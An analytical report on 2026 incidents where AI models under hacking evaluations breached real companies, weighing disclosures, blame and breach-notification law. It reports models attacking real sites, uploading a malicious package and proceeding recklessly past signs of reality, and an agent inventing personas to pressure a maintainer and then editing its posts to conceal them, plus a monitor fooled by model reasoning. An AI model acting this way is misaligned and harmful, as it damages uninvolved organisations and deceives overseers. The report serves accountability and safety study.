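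The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that Irregular gave no total, only expressions such as "a handful", and reported objections from security specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found "a lot of marketing spin" in the post. His main criticism was that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also objected to Irregular's assurance that it had no evidence of "a customer's systems being breached". Irregular's customers are the labs, not the companies whose systems the models entered. Woodward thought the assurance was probably true as intended but potentially misleading in context.

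That criticism seems right. A bad batch of brake pads can cause forty crashes, and nobody would report them as one crash. Woodward was less convincing when he said that Irregular had contradicted itself by also linking internet access to many incidents at several organisations. Irregular's statement could refer to incidents elsewhere, including some unrelated to Irregular.

Woodward also said that only one of three explanations for the shared company name could be the operative cause. The three were human oversight, a domain too obscure for the check to find, and new domains appearing after a test is built. But the first two are compatible, because somebody can easily overlook an obscure domain, and Irregular lists the third among its lessons for the future, not in its account of what went wrong. Woodward is still right that rechecking names regularly would prevent this kind of accident only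 if the real domain was newer than the test. Irregular did not say whether it was.

The Record wrote that the post did not say whether anyone had notified the victims. The post as it stands says twice that they were notified, but gives no dates or names.

Irregular's defence of its monitoring has some merit. Its logs are full of hacking because that is what it tests, so an ordinary alarm would go off constantly. The breaches usually came hundreds of steps into a run, and tests for a new model typically had to be finished in 48 to 72 hours. But a monitor can detect that a machine that should be offline is exchanging data with an outside address without distinguishing authorised hacking from unauthorised. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec made a broader version of this objection, saying Irregular should have solved the problem before selling the service.

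### How many breaches were there?

The four labs' disclosures add up to nine incidents if each organisation a lab's models entered counts as one: four for Anthropic, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic counted this way, so it treated the four runs against the namesake company as one incident. Irregular counted causes instead of organisations, which gave a total of one.

Victims are harder to count, because the same organisation may appear in several labs' statements. Call the number of distinct victims $N$. It can't be smaller than the longest single list, and it can't be larger than all the lists added together:

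$$\max(4, 1, 1, 3) = 4 \;\le\; N \;\le\; 4 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 9$$

This assumes that the January victim was not one of Anthropic's other three, which Anthropic's wording suggests but doesn't state.

The best estimate is six or seven victims. Irregular's account implies that the website in OpenAI's disclosure belonged to the namesake company. One of Google's three victims was probably the same company, because Sabin reports that Gemini's fictional target also shared a real company's name. The other two Google cases involved credentials from a public repository and don't resemble the PyPI, neighbour or January breaches. If those two victims are new, there were six in total, and Meta's victim could be one of them or a seventh.

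| What counts as one | Lowest number | Highest number |
|---|---|---|
| A shared underlying issue, as Irregular counts | 1 | 1 |
| An organisation entered, by however many labs' models | 4 | 9 |
| One lab's models entering one organisation, as Anthropic counts | 9 | 9 |
| A test run that ended in a breach | 10 | Unknown |

At least ten runs were involved, seven from Anthropic and at least one from each of the other three labs. The total is unknown because those three labs have not said how many of their runs were involved.

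The PyPI breach could raise the count of victims further. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that ran the package belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sealed environments to inspect them. Counting the other 14 as separate victims would raise the maximum to 23, though most of their owners would be unlikely to call it a breach. These limits cover only disclosed breaches. The same method would have given a maximum of five victims on 14 August, when Irregular published its account.

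### Why the rates don't match

Anthropic found six breaching runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular gave a rate of "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations". The two rates are compatible, but neither confirms the other because they have different denominators.

Anthropic divided by every evaluation run it had identified in which Claude could have obtained internet access, regardless of who built the test. Irregular divided by the number of its own more elaborate exercises, apparently across all its customers. The numerators may differ too, because Anthropic counted runs while Irregular referred to incidents, and what Anthropic called an incident could include several runs. The seventh run, from January, can't simply be added to Anthropic's fraction because it came from transcripts that the first search had missed.

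Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. Dividing the same seven breaching runs by that total gives a rate of about one in 69 million, which makes breaches look rarer even though the tests were no safer.

If Irregular's breach rate was below 1 in 10,000, it must have run more than 10,000 simulations for each one that ended in a breach. At least ten such runs are known. Excluding the January run, which Anthropic had not yet disclosed when Irregular gave the ratio, leaves nine, which implies more than 90,000 simulations. That is possible for a vendor that runs thousands for each new model, but nobody outside can check it without a total.

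Neither company has published the share of runs of that one scenario that ended in an attack on the namesake website. That figure would be more useful to the site's owner than either of the rates they did publish, because it would better measure how dangerous the scenario was. If Anthropic had run the scenario 400 times (an invented number), for example, four attacks would be a rate of one in 100.

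### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the breaches to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's conduct departs from what its developers intend. People had told the models something false about their surroundings, and the models had acted on it. Anthropic said the distinction between the two kinds of failure wasn't sharp. On 31 August, it described a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. By 9 September, it was calling the behaviour misaligned and describing *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, in which it pursues the task even though this could cause harm.

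The best evidence came from resampling. Researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen step, edited the model's context and had the model continue from there many times. If a false belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common.

Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from just before the model committed to uploading the malicious package, adding clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the sandbox stayed at around 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays.

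A second experiment supports the finding of bias. When Mythos 5 reviewed the results of its commands one at a time, without the rest of the run, it classified 79 per cent of them as probably coming from real systems. During the run, it had clearly done so for about 1 per cent.

Opus 4.7 failed differently. It wrote in its reasoning that the namesake site was real, but attacked it anyway on the assumption that it belonged to the exercise. Given further proof that the company existed, it still acted against the site in 67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 per cent before. A banner on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and most of those cases were harmless reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. So the model was reckless, but one sentence in the prompt might well have prevented the worst of the breaches, which supports part of Anthropic's July diagnosis.

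The research model's case undermines a different part of Anthropic's July account, in which the company took some comfort from the fact that its most recent model stopped when it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each block of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be $1 - 0.945^{10}$, or about 43 per cent. If the decisions were closely linked, the model might never stop. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

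Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have limits. The edited transcripts already contained the model's earlier steps towards an attack, which may have made it more likely to continue, and other AI models did much of the grading.

Anthropic said it had based its early claim on a preliminary analysis that it cut short to disclose quickly. Six days from discovery to publication is quick, but Anthropic could have published the facts on 30 July without yet giving a diagnosis.

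The new diagnosis changes who could have prevented the breaches. Anthropic still believes that none of them would have happened in a properly isolated environment, so the open connection remains a cause. But it also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without. It released the version without them because staff found it much more usable and the safety tests showed only a small difference. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably made the model less aligned, though it hasn't found a definite cause for the biased reasoning. Irregular could not have known about that decision or corrected it. Anthropic's own monitoring didn't make up for it either. The company conceded in its August statement that its spring security drive had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above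 all".

Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, called the August statement more candid than most but objected to its language. They argued that words like "motivated reasoning" and "willing" suggest a machine with intentions, when people had built the incentives that the models followed. They pointed to Anthropic's admission that it had been producing training exercises faster than it could check them. Their objection doesn't affect the resampling results, which concern what the models did. It is a fair warning about blame, because a company that calls its model reckless can seem to be blaming someone other than itself.

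Google's account has the same weakness as Anthropic's first one. Nine days after Anthropic's reassessment, Sabin reported that Gemini had stopped as soon as it realised the companies were real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says that the model reportedly retrieved no information from their systems. Server logs could confirm that no information was retrieved, but checking why Gemini stopped requires knowing what it had realised and when. Even if Sabin's report is correct, the research model's replays show that one good outcome proves little.

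### A government institute reports on its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in the same week of July but handled the publicity very differently. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers one evaluation of seven models on two practice networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. AISI listed 19 such actions and attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

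In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real software project, then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, and most of the 19 actions were attempts rather than successful break-ins. AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

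AISI reported one incident involving 10 runs and 19 actions. It also published how many times it ran each model, so readers can calculate separate rates. Both actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs involved Mythos 5. The rates are 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are far higher than Anthropic's one in 23,500, partly because AISI's total includes only runs of one test, in which every agent had internet access.

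AISI disclosed that it had deliberately opened that connection so that agents could download tools, and it listed its own choices among the causes. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, and it had been slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. Its general security monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI told GitHub, the site where most of the activity took place, before publishing, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted.

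Being this open was easier for AISI than for Irregular. AISI had designed and run the test, kept the records, and had no competing customers whose announcements it needed to wait for. But it had to name two labs whose cooperation it depends on, and it published a week after the alarm.

The labs described the same events more narrowly. OpenAI reported its model's two actions in detail and attributed the other actions to "another lab", although AISI named the model as Mythos 5. In one of OpenAI's two, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that the other lab's agent had left in public. OpenAI could see its model pick up the token, and Anthropic's transcripts would show where it came from, but only AISI had both pieces of information.

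In August, Anthropic described what Mythos 5 had done as "a series of unauthorized actions" on the live internet. It left AISI's incident out of its September assessment and said it planned to assess that incident separately. The September assessment's statement that Claude never tried to conceal its actions was true of the four breaches at Irregular, but it doesn't cover AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 edited its posts to hide what it was doing.

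## How can true but partial statements hide who was responsible?

A partial disclosure is a public account that covers only what one party knows or chooses to tell. Even if every sentence in it is true, it can mislead readers about who could have prevented a breach. Securities law forbids companies from misleading investors with some kinds of half-truth, but readers of a company's blog post mostly have to spot the gaps themselves.

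### Ways of leaving something out

A company can count causes instead of victims, as Irregular did when its spokesperson told Martin that three labs' incidents were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". An engineer trying to prevent a repeat needs that count, but it's no use to the owner of a hacked website who wants to know how many intruders got in, because a single cause counts as one however many victims there are.

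A company can describe a cause without saying who was responsible for it. In July, Anthropic reported a "misunderstanding" with Irregular but didn't say who had said what, or whose job it was to check. A month later, it described the cause as a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment, which puts the fault on the vendor's side. When a cause isn't tied to anyone, it can also be attributed to the wrong company. Constantin attributed the misunderstanding to OpenAI, which had written only of a misconfiguration.

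A reassurance about a breach can be true and still leave out the people who were harmed. OpenAI reported that Irregular had found no impact "beyond the affected site's own data". That is good news for other websites, but a site's own data may well include its users' names and messages. OpenAI didn't say whether it did here.

A company can also blame somebody it doesn't name. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a briefing by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, repeats Modal's explanation that its platform was not compromised and that a customer had left an application open to anyone. This is probably right, but only the customer could explain why the application was open, and outsiders don't know who that customer is.

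Companies that speak late can say less by referring to what others have already said. Meta confirmed its breach six days after Anthropic's first post. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service in a way similar to previously reported cases. Anthropic alone had reported three different breaches by then, so readers learn very little from the comparison. Meta benefited from speaking third, though it may not have waited on purpose.

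"Our investigation is continuing" is nearly always true, and a company can say it truthfully while still checking details, even if it already knows the answer to the question. Irregular gave Martin this reply when it already knew about Google's breaches. The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", then declined to clarify whether "issues" meant wrong settings or undisclosed breaches.

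Finally, a company can explain a breach by saying what its model believed. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Google's Heather Adkins as saying that Gemini had believed the three websites were part of the authorised test. This explanation makes the attack sound like an honest mistake, and few outsiders can dispute it. McKay (2026), in *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May*, points out that researchers mostly have to trust a model's account of itself.

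Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can accurately report what a model wrote and still be wrong about why the model acted. After the breaches, Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads models' written reasoning. The monitor would have missed Mythos 5's malicious upload to PyPI because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

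A judgement of this kind also helped Google decide whether to tell the public. McKay recounts that Google concluded Gemini had stopped itself appropriately and so had not shown misalignment, and on that basis saw no need for a public announcement. Google reportedly did think the US government should know.

### Why everyone can be right

These statements rarely contradict one another, partly because they cover different subjects. Irregular mostly explained what it had to fix, and Anthropic mostly explained what its models had done.

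The word "cause" adds to the problem because people reserve it for whatever departs from the normal course of things, as H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed in *Causation in the Law* (1959). A fire needs oxygen, but people don't usually call the oxygen its cause. Each company in a shared project is likely to regard its own habits as normal, so the companies can disagree about what caused a breach. A lab that always tests with safeguards off sees that as background and the open internet connection as the cause. A vendor that often runs tests with internet access may see the connection as background and the model's straying outside the test as the cause.

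In the invented example from the start of this report, a lab's model being tested on a vendor's network broke into a real shop that had the same name as the practice target. Suppose that six conditions were all necessary for the breach.

| Condition | Who controlled it | What would have prevented the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The test network had an open internet connection | Vendor | Closing the connection |
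| The practice shop had a real shop's name | Vendor | Choosing another name |
| The prompt set no scope | Lab | Listing the permitted targets |
| The model continued after signs that the shop was real | Lab | Using a model that stops |
| Nobody monitored the run live | Lab and vendor | An alarm that halts the run |
| The shop used a default password | Shop | Changing the password |

Let $c_i$ be 1 if condition $i$ held and 0 if it didn't. Then the breach is

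$$B = c_1 c_2 c_3 c_4 c_5 c_6$$

and setting any one of the six to zero makes $B$ zero.

Each party then publishes a statement. The lab explains that its vendor had left the practice network online, that the vendor's practice target happened to have the same name as a real shop, and that the shop was using a default password. The vendor explains that the model left the practice network although nobody had told it to, that the lab's prompt contained no limits, and that the shop lacked basic security. The shop says that an AI model attacked it from a practice network that somebody should have sealed.

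All three parties are telling the truth, but none has mentioned anything under its own control. Someone who collected all three statements could recover five of the six conditions, but not monitoring. The lab and the vendor shared responsibility for monitoring, so neither could mention it without implicating itself, and the shop had no way of knowing about it. A shared duty is especially easy to leave out, even when every party publishes something.

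Of the real statements, Meta's comes closest to naming only other parties' failures. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*) and then a vulnerability at another company. Irregular admitted its own mistakes with the name and the connection, but also pointed to the hacked site's poor security. Anthropic's July post is the best counterexample, because it shows that a company can publish quickly and still name its own part. A patient reader can find all six conditions in it, including the missing limits in Anthropic's own prompt and the lack of live monitoring on both sides.

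The conditions behind real breaches are also rarely as necessary as the invented ones. Anthropic's neighbour breach, for instance, involved no shared name. But some of the missing safeguards would probably have prevented a breach on their own. Anthropic had switched off hacking filters for the original tests. It later tested the filters that ship with Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, and found they would have blocked all three breaches it examined in depth.

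If we divide the blame by counting rows in the table, the shares depend on how finely someone describes each party's failures, and the party writing the description has an interest in the result. The shop has one row of six, or about 17 per cent. If the investigator lists "default password" and "no limit on login attempts" as separate conditions, because fixing either would have kept the model out, the shop has two rows of seven, or about 29 per cent, for the same conduct.

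### Does the victim's weak security count?

The shop's password was a cause of the breach by the same test as the other five conditions, but that doesn't mean the shop shares responsibility with the lab and the vendor.

The shop owes its customers reasonable care with their data, but it owes the lab no duty, including any duty to secure its systems in case the lab's model reaches them. The lab and the vendor chose to run a hacking test and could have taken precautions against this specific danger, while the shop didn't know the test existed.

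Closing the connection would also have protected every potential victim, which fixing one company's security could not do. In the neighbour breach, the research model was scanning thousands of targets, so if the company it got into had had better security, the model might have moved on to the next weak one. In the namesake breach, the model was targeting one particular company, so better security there might have prevented the breach altogether, but the lab and the vendor would still have had a hacking model running on the open internet.

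The shop's weak security seems best treated as a separate failure, for which it answers to its customers, and not as a reason to reduce what the lab and the vendor owe. The best argument against this is that criminals attack weak sites all the time, and a victim who never bears any of the blame has less reason to fix anything. Some courts do reduce compensation when the injured party was careless. But the shop's duty to its customers already gives it a reason to change the password.

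Irregular also argued that the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any specific model, because most advanced models would have found the victim's site easy to exploit. That is a fair point about capabilities. But the ease of the attack has no bearing on whether a model should have carried it out, and Anthropic later found a good deal that was notable on that question.

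### Many hands and a machine

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described *the problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person could know or control, and blaming the whole group, because that obscures what each member did. He preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses only those who weren't negligent in remaining ignorant.

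Because of that last condition, Anthropic's and Irregular's statements that they didn't know about the open connection settle very little on Thompson's view until someone establishes whether they should have checked. Anthropic accepted that careful validation beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996 and added three further barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as a fact of nature, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. The first two are easy to recognise in 2026. Calling a failure a "misconfiguration" without saying who configured the machine can make it sound like a natural event, and explaining a failure by what the model believed comes close to blaming the computer. Nissenbaum's remedies included explicit standards of care and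 strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Strict liability would get victims paid sooner, but a company can pay without explaining what it did. Nissenbaum distinguished accountability from liability for much this reason.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it, at least to some degree. He said the makers and users of a machine that learns may be unable to do either, so nobody will be responsible for some harms. He called this the *responsibility gap*.

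Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that any responsibility gap would come from human choices about how to design AI systems and who should answer for them, so people can choose differently. Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that there is a gap, arguing that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with such machines. A more direct argument is that someone who releases a system they can't predict is responsible for releasing it.

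The last reply is especially strong for safety tests. Anthropic wrote that such testing happens before release because the lab doesn't yet know what the model can do. A lab that tests for that reason can't use the model's unpredictability to excuse a leaky sandbox. Matthias may still be right about some of the details. During the PyPI breach, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number it needed for an email account. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for failing to foresee that, but people could foresee, without knowing the specifics, that a hacking model with internet access might do something harmful.

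In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish described *moral crumple zones*, people who take the blame when an automated system fails although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and these people absorb blame in a way that protects the system's reputation. Her examples included the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

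It would be a stretch to call Irregular a crumple zone in Elish's sense, because it built and controlled the test network. A better candidate is whichever employee chose the fictional company's name. Irregular attributed the clash of names to "human oversight" in a check its engineers typically make. Readers could easily take that to mean one person's mistake, but the more serious failure was that a naming mistake could let the test reach a real business. The hacked company also fits in part, since it had no say in the test and then read about its own poor security. But the nearest person sometimes did cause the accident, so an investigator has to find out how much control they had before deciding whether they are a crumple zone.

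### What silence reveals

Leaving something out shouldn't work, according to a well-known result in economics. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it or keep quiet, but can't lie.

Suppose equal numbers of vendors have zero, one, two and three undisclosed incidents, and clients assume a silent vendor has the average number, 1.5. Vendors with zero or one benefit from proving it, so they disclose. The average among the silent vendors is then 2.5, so those with two disclose as well. Only vendors with three have nothing to gain from disclosing, so everyone can infer that a vendor who stays silent has three. Economists call this *unravelling*.

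The argument requires that proof is easy to provide, that clients pay attention, and that clients know the vendor knows its own record. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that without the last condition, firms with bad news can stay silent and pass for firms that don't know yet, because a firm usually can't prove its own ignorance.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that 20 of every 100 vendors have more incidents than they have disclosed, and that a vendor speaks only if it has finished its audit and found nothing more. Write $b$ for the share with more incidents and $f$ for the share of audits that are finished. Then the chance that a silent vendor has more is

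$$P(\text{more} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

If 60 per cent of audits are finished, 32 of the 80 clean vendors are still silent because they don't know they are clean. The other 20 vendors are silent too, so 20 of the 52 silent vendors, or 38 per cent, are not clean.

| Audits finished | Silent vendors with more incidents | Silent clean vendors | Chance that a silent vendor has more | Chance that it has more and knows it |
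|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 80 | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 20 | 32 | 38% | 23% |
| 95% | 20 | 4 | 83% | 79% |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The last column assumes that audits finish at the same rate for both groups and find whatever is there. At 95 per cent, most silent vendors are hiding something they know about, but at 60 per cent most aren't, and it would be unfair to treat them as though they were.

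When Irregular declined to answer on 7 August, outsiders couldn't tell which row of the table applied. But the model shows that an unfinished audit is useful to a firm with bad news, because clients can't be sure what the firm's silence means while it can say it is still investigating.

A published end date for the audit would remove much of that protection. Irregular gave no end date in its August post and promised to share further findings "where relevant". Woodward also complained to The Record that the repairs had no dates or named owners, and said that an outside reader couldn't falsify anything in the post.

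### Honest reasons for saying less

Any innocent reason for silence, not just an unfinished audit, makes silence weaker evidence that a vendor has more incidents. In the case where 95 per cent of audits are finished, if contracts forbid half of the clean vendors with finished audits from saying anything, 38 more clean vendors join the silent group. The chance that a silent vendor has more incidents then falls from 83 per cent to 32 per cent (20 in 62). The contracts may be entirely reasonable, but they make it easier for vendors with more incidents to hide them.

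Such contracts are probably common among vendors that serve competing labs. Irregular argued that companies should share evidence such as transcripts only under a framework they have agreed on in advance. That seems sensible, but evidently no such framework was in place.

The simplest reason for a partial account is missing evidence. Anthropic could not have reported its January breach in July, because it hadn't yet found the transcripts. Anthropic says its staff found them only while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR.

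Victims can have good reasons to want a partial account. A transcript of a successful break-in is almost a set of instructions, which other attackers can use until the victim fixes the weakness. Anthropic said it withheld most of its transcripts in July to protect the affected organisations.

Security researchers follow a similar custom when they keep a software flaw private until the maker has repaired it. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, thought Google was using that custom as an excuse. He told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks McKay quotes, that this was "a very different problem". He seems right, at least once the holes are closed. Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret protects potential victims, but Google's breaches were four months old when it confirmed them, and it could have described them without identifying the companies.

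Legal advice is perhaps the strongest reason companies give partial accounts, and the hardest to see from outside. McGregor (2026) discusses this in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, a reflection on eight years of running the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI. Companies are often best placed to explain their own failures, but an honest written account is also what an injured person's lawyer would most like to find. The lawyer may be able to obtain it through discovery, the procedure in a lawsuit that makes each side hand over relevant documents. Many companies therefore collect bug reports and user complaints instead, which contain some of the same information without the word "harm".

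McGregor recommends that companies record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the findings into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could well make the next product safer, but it would do much less for the people already affected, who might see the improved product and never learn what was wrong with the old one.

A company with a good reason to withhold information can often still say that it is doing so. Anthropic did this with its transcripts, so readers knew what was missing and why. This is harder for a vendor whose contracts forbid it from revealing even that an incident happened, because "we aren't allowed to say" sounds like confirmation. That reply would protect the client only if the vendor also gave it when there had been no incident.

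## What do data breach notification laws require when a vendor is involved?

When an outsider gets hold of personal data, data breach notification laws require the organisation responsible for the data to tell a regulator, the people concerned or both. If another company was holding the data on that organisation's behalf, that company must tell the organisation, which must then notify the regulator, the people concerned or both.

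The holder is usually called a vendor, which here means a firm that stores or processes somebody else's data, such as a payroll company. The word had a broader meaning in the tests of 2026. Irregular held no data for the companies whose systems the models entered, so the two-step duty did not apply between Irregular and those companies. The rules still determine what the companies had to report, and they are an obvious model for anyone designing AI incident reports.

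### Three versions of the duty

California's law, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect in July 2003. Under the current text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), a business that owns or licenses personal information must tell California residents when it learns that an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted data, or probably has. The law originally set no number of days, but SB 446, an amendment in force since 1 January 2026, sets a limit of 30. A business can take longer if the police need it to wait, or to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems. The second exception is wide, because many companies are still determining the scope after a month. A business that only maintains the data must tell the owner "immediately". The owner then has 30 days from that notice to tell residents, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens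 data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025).

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, the owner is a *controller*, because it decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor is a *processor*. Article 33 requires the controller to notify the regulator of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The controller must do this within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, but can send the details in phases. Under Article 34, it must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high.

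The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that the 72 hours begin when a controller becomes aware of a breach, meaning it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the controller hears of a possible breach from a journalist or a member of the public, it may investigate briefly first. If it hears from its own processor, the board in principle considers it aware at once. The processor must avoid "undue delay" but has no deadline in hours or days.

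American health law calls a hospital or insurer a *covered entity* and a vendor that handles patients' data on its behalf a *business associate*. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Notification by a business associate* (2009), the vendor must tell the hospital within 60 days and identify each affected patient as far as it can. The 60 days start when the vendor knows of the breach or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence", so the vendor can't extend the deadline by not looking. The hospital then has up to 60 days to notify patients, so a patient may lawfully wait up to 120 days. If the vendor is legally the hospital's agent, the vendor's knowledge counts as the hospital's, and both 60-day periods start at the same time.

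| Law | Vendor tells owner | Owner tells the people affected | Owner tells the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Immediately after discovery | Within 30 days of discovery or of the vendor's notice, with exceptions | A copy within 15 days of telling consumers, if more than 500 residents are affected |
| GDPR | Without undue delay | Without undue delay, if the risk is high | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk is unlikely |
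| US health rule | Within 60 days of discovery | Within 60 days of discovery | Within 60 days if 500 or more people are affected; otherwise within 60 days of the end of the year |

The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and limiting reports to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that talks could not begin until the Parliament had agreed its own. No obligation had changed by 3 November, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

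None of these laws requires the organization sending a notice to say who could have prevented the breach. California prescribes headings such as "What Happened?" and "What You Can Do", but a general description is enough under "What Happened?". The EDPB suggests that a controller may find it useful to name a processor that caused a breach, particularly if other controllers use the same one. Naming the processor would have helped in the summer of 2026, but the EDPB does not require it.

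### Change Healthcare: who sends 190 million letters?

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processes insurance claims and payments for much of the American health care system. A criminal spent ten days inside its systems before the company noticed on 21 February 2024, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Announces Lawsuit against Change Healthcare* (2026). For months afterwards, hospitals did not know whether they or Change would have to notify the patients.

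Change's two legal roles were part of the difficulty. In March, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) and another hospital group argued that Change usually acted as a clearinghouse, a business that converts claims between formats. Health law treats a clearinghouse as a covered entity, with its own duty to notify patients. For other customers, Change was a business associate, and the hospital had the duty to notify patients. The groups also warned that patients could receive several notices about the same breach.

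The US Department of Health and Human Services replied in its *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* that hospitals could delegate notification to Change and that only one organisation needed to complete it, but that hospitals remained responsible for making sure it happened. CHIME (2024), an association of health technology executives, and four medical groups wrote back to ask what delegation meant if the hospital "remains responsible". They also asked what a doctor should do if Change was a subcontractor of the doctor's own vendor, or if the doctor had ended the contract years ago and patients' data had still appeared online.

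HHS also decided that a hospital's 60 days would not start until Change had given it the information it needed. This was fair to hospitals, which could not notify patients they had not identified, but it made the timing of patients' notices depend on how fast Change worked. At the end of July, UnitedHealth still said on its website that it was "not announcing an official breach notification at this time", while offering to send notices for any customer that wanted this.

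Change had by then filed a report with the department on 19 July, 149 days after it discovered the attack. It reported 500 people affected, the minimum for a listing on the department's public website, and said it was still counting. By October it had sent about 100 million notices. It raised the count to about 190 million in January 2025 and to 192.7 million in July 2025. Phased reporting allows such revisions, and filing a placeholder is better than filing nothing. But readers could mistake the placeholder for an estimate, and the July 2025 figure was about 385,000 times larger.

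Delegating the notices to Change eventually worked. HIPAA Journal reported that about 1.3 million of the 192.7 million people were attributable solely to organisations that chose to send their own notices, so Change's process covered more than 99 per cent. Identifying the people whose data the criminal had taken was the slow part. An earlier agreement about who should write the letters would have saved the hospitals months of worry, but it would not have helped identify those people.

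State prosecutors blame Change for the delay. The Nebraska Attorney General alleges that notice came almost five months after the breach was discovered, and only after the state had asked about it. A court has refused to dismiss that case, and Iowa filed its own in March 2026. Neither the ruling nor the filing settles whether Change broke the law.

### Blackbaud: a wrong assurance, passed on

Blackbaud sells software that charities, universities and hospitals use to manage their donors. In 2020 it told its customers about a data breach, but some of what it told them was wrong.

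An intruder got into Blackbaud's systems in February 2020. The company discovered the intrusion in May, paid a ransom, and on 16 July notified more than 13,000 customers. It told them that the intruder had not accessed bank account details or Social Security numbers. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, Blackbaud's technology and customer relations staff learned within days that the intruder had taken some of this information unencrypted. They did not tell the executives responsible for the company's public statements, and Blackbaud had no procedure to ensure that they did. The company publicly corrected its statement on 29 September.

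By then, many charities had repeated the assurance to their donors. The charities owned the data and had the legal duty to notify, but the evidence was on Blackbaud's servers, so they had little choice but to trust what the company told them. One vendor's mistake was therefore repeated in thousands of separate notices, and a donor who received notices from two charities might reasonably have thought that each confirmed the other.

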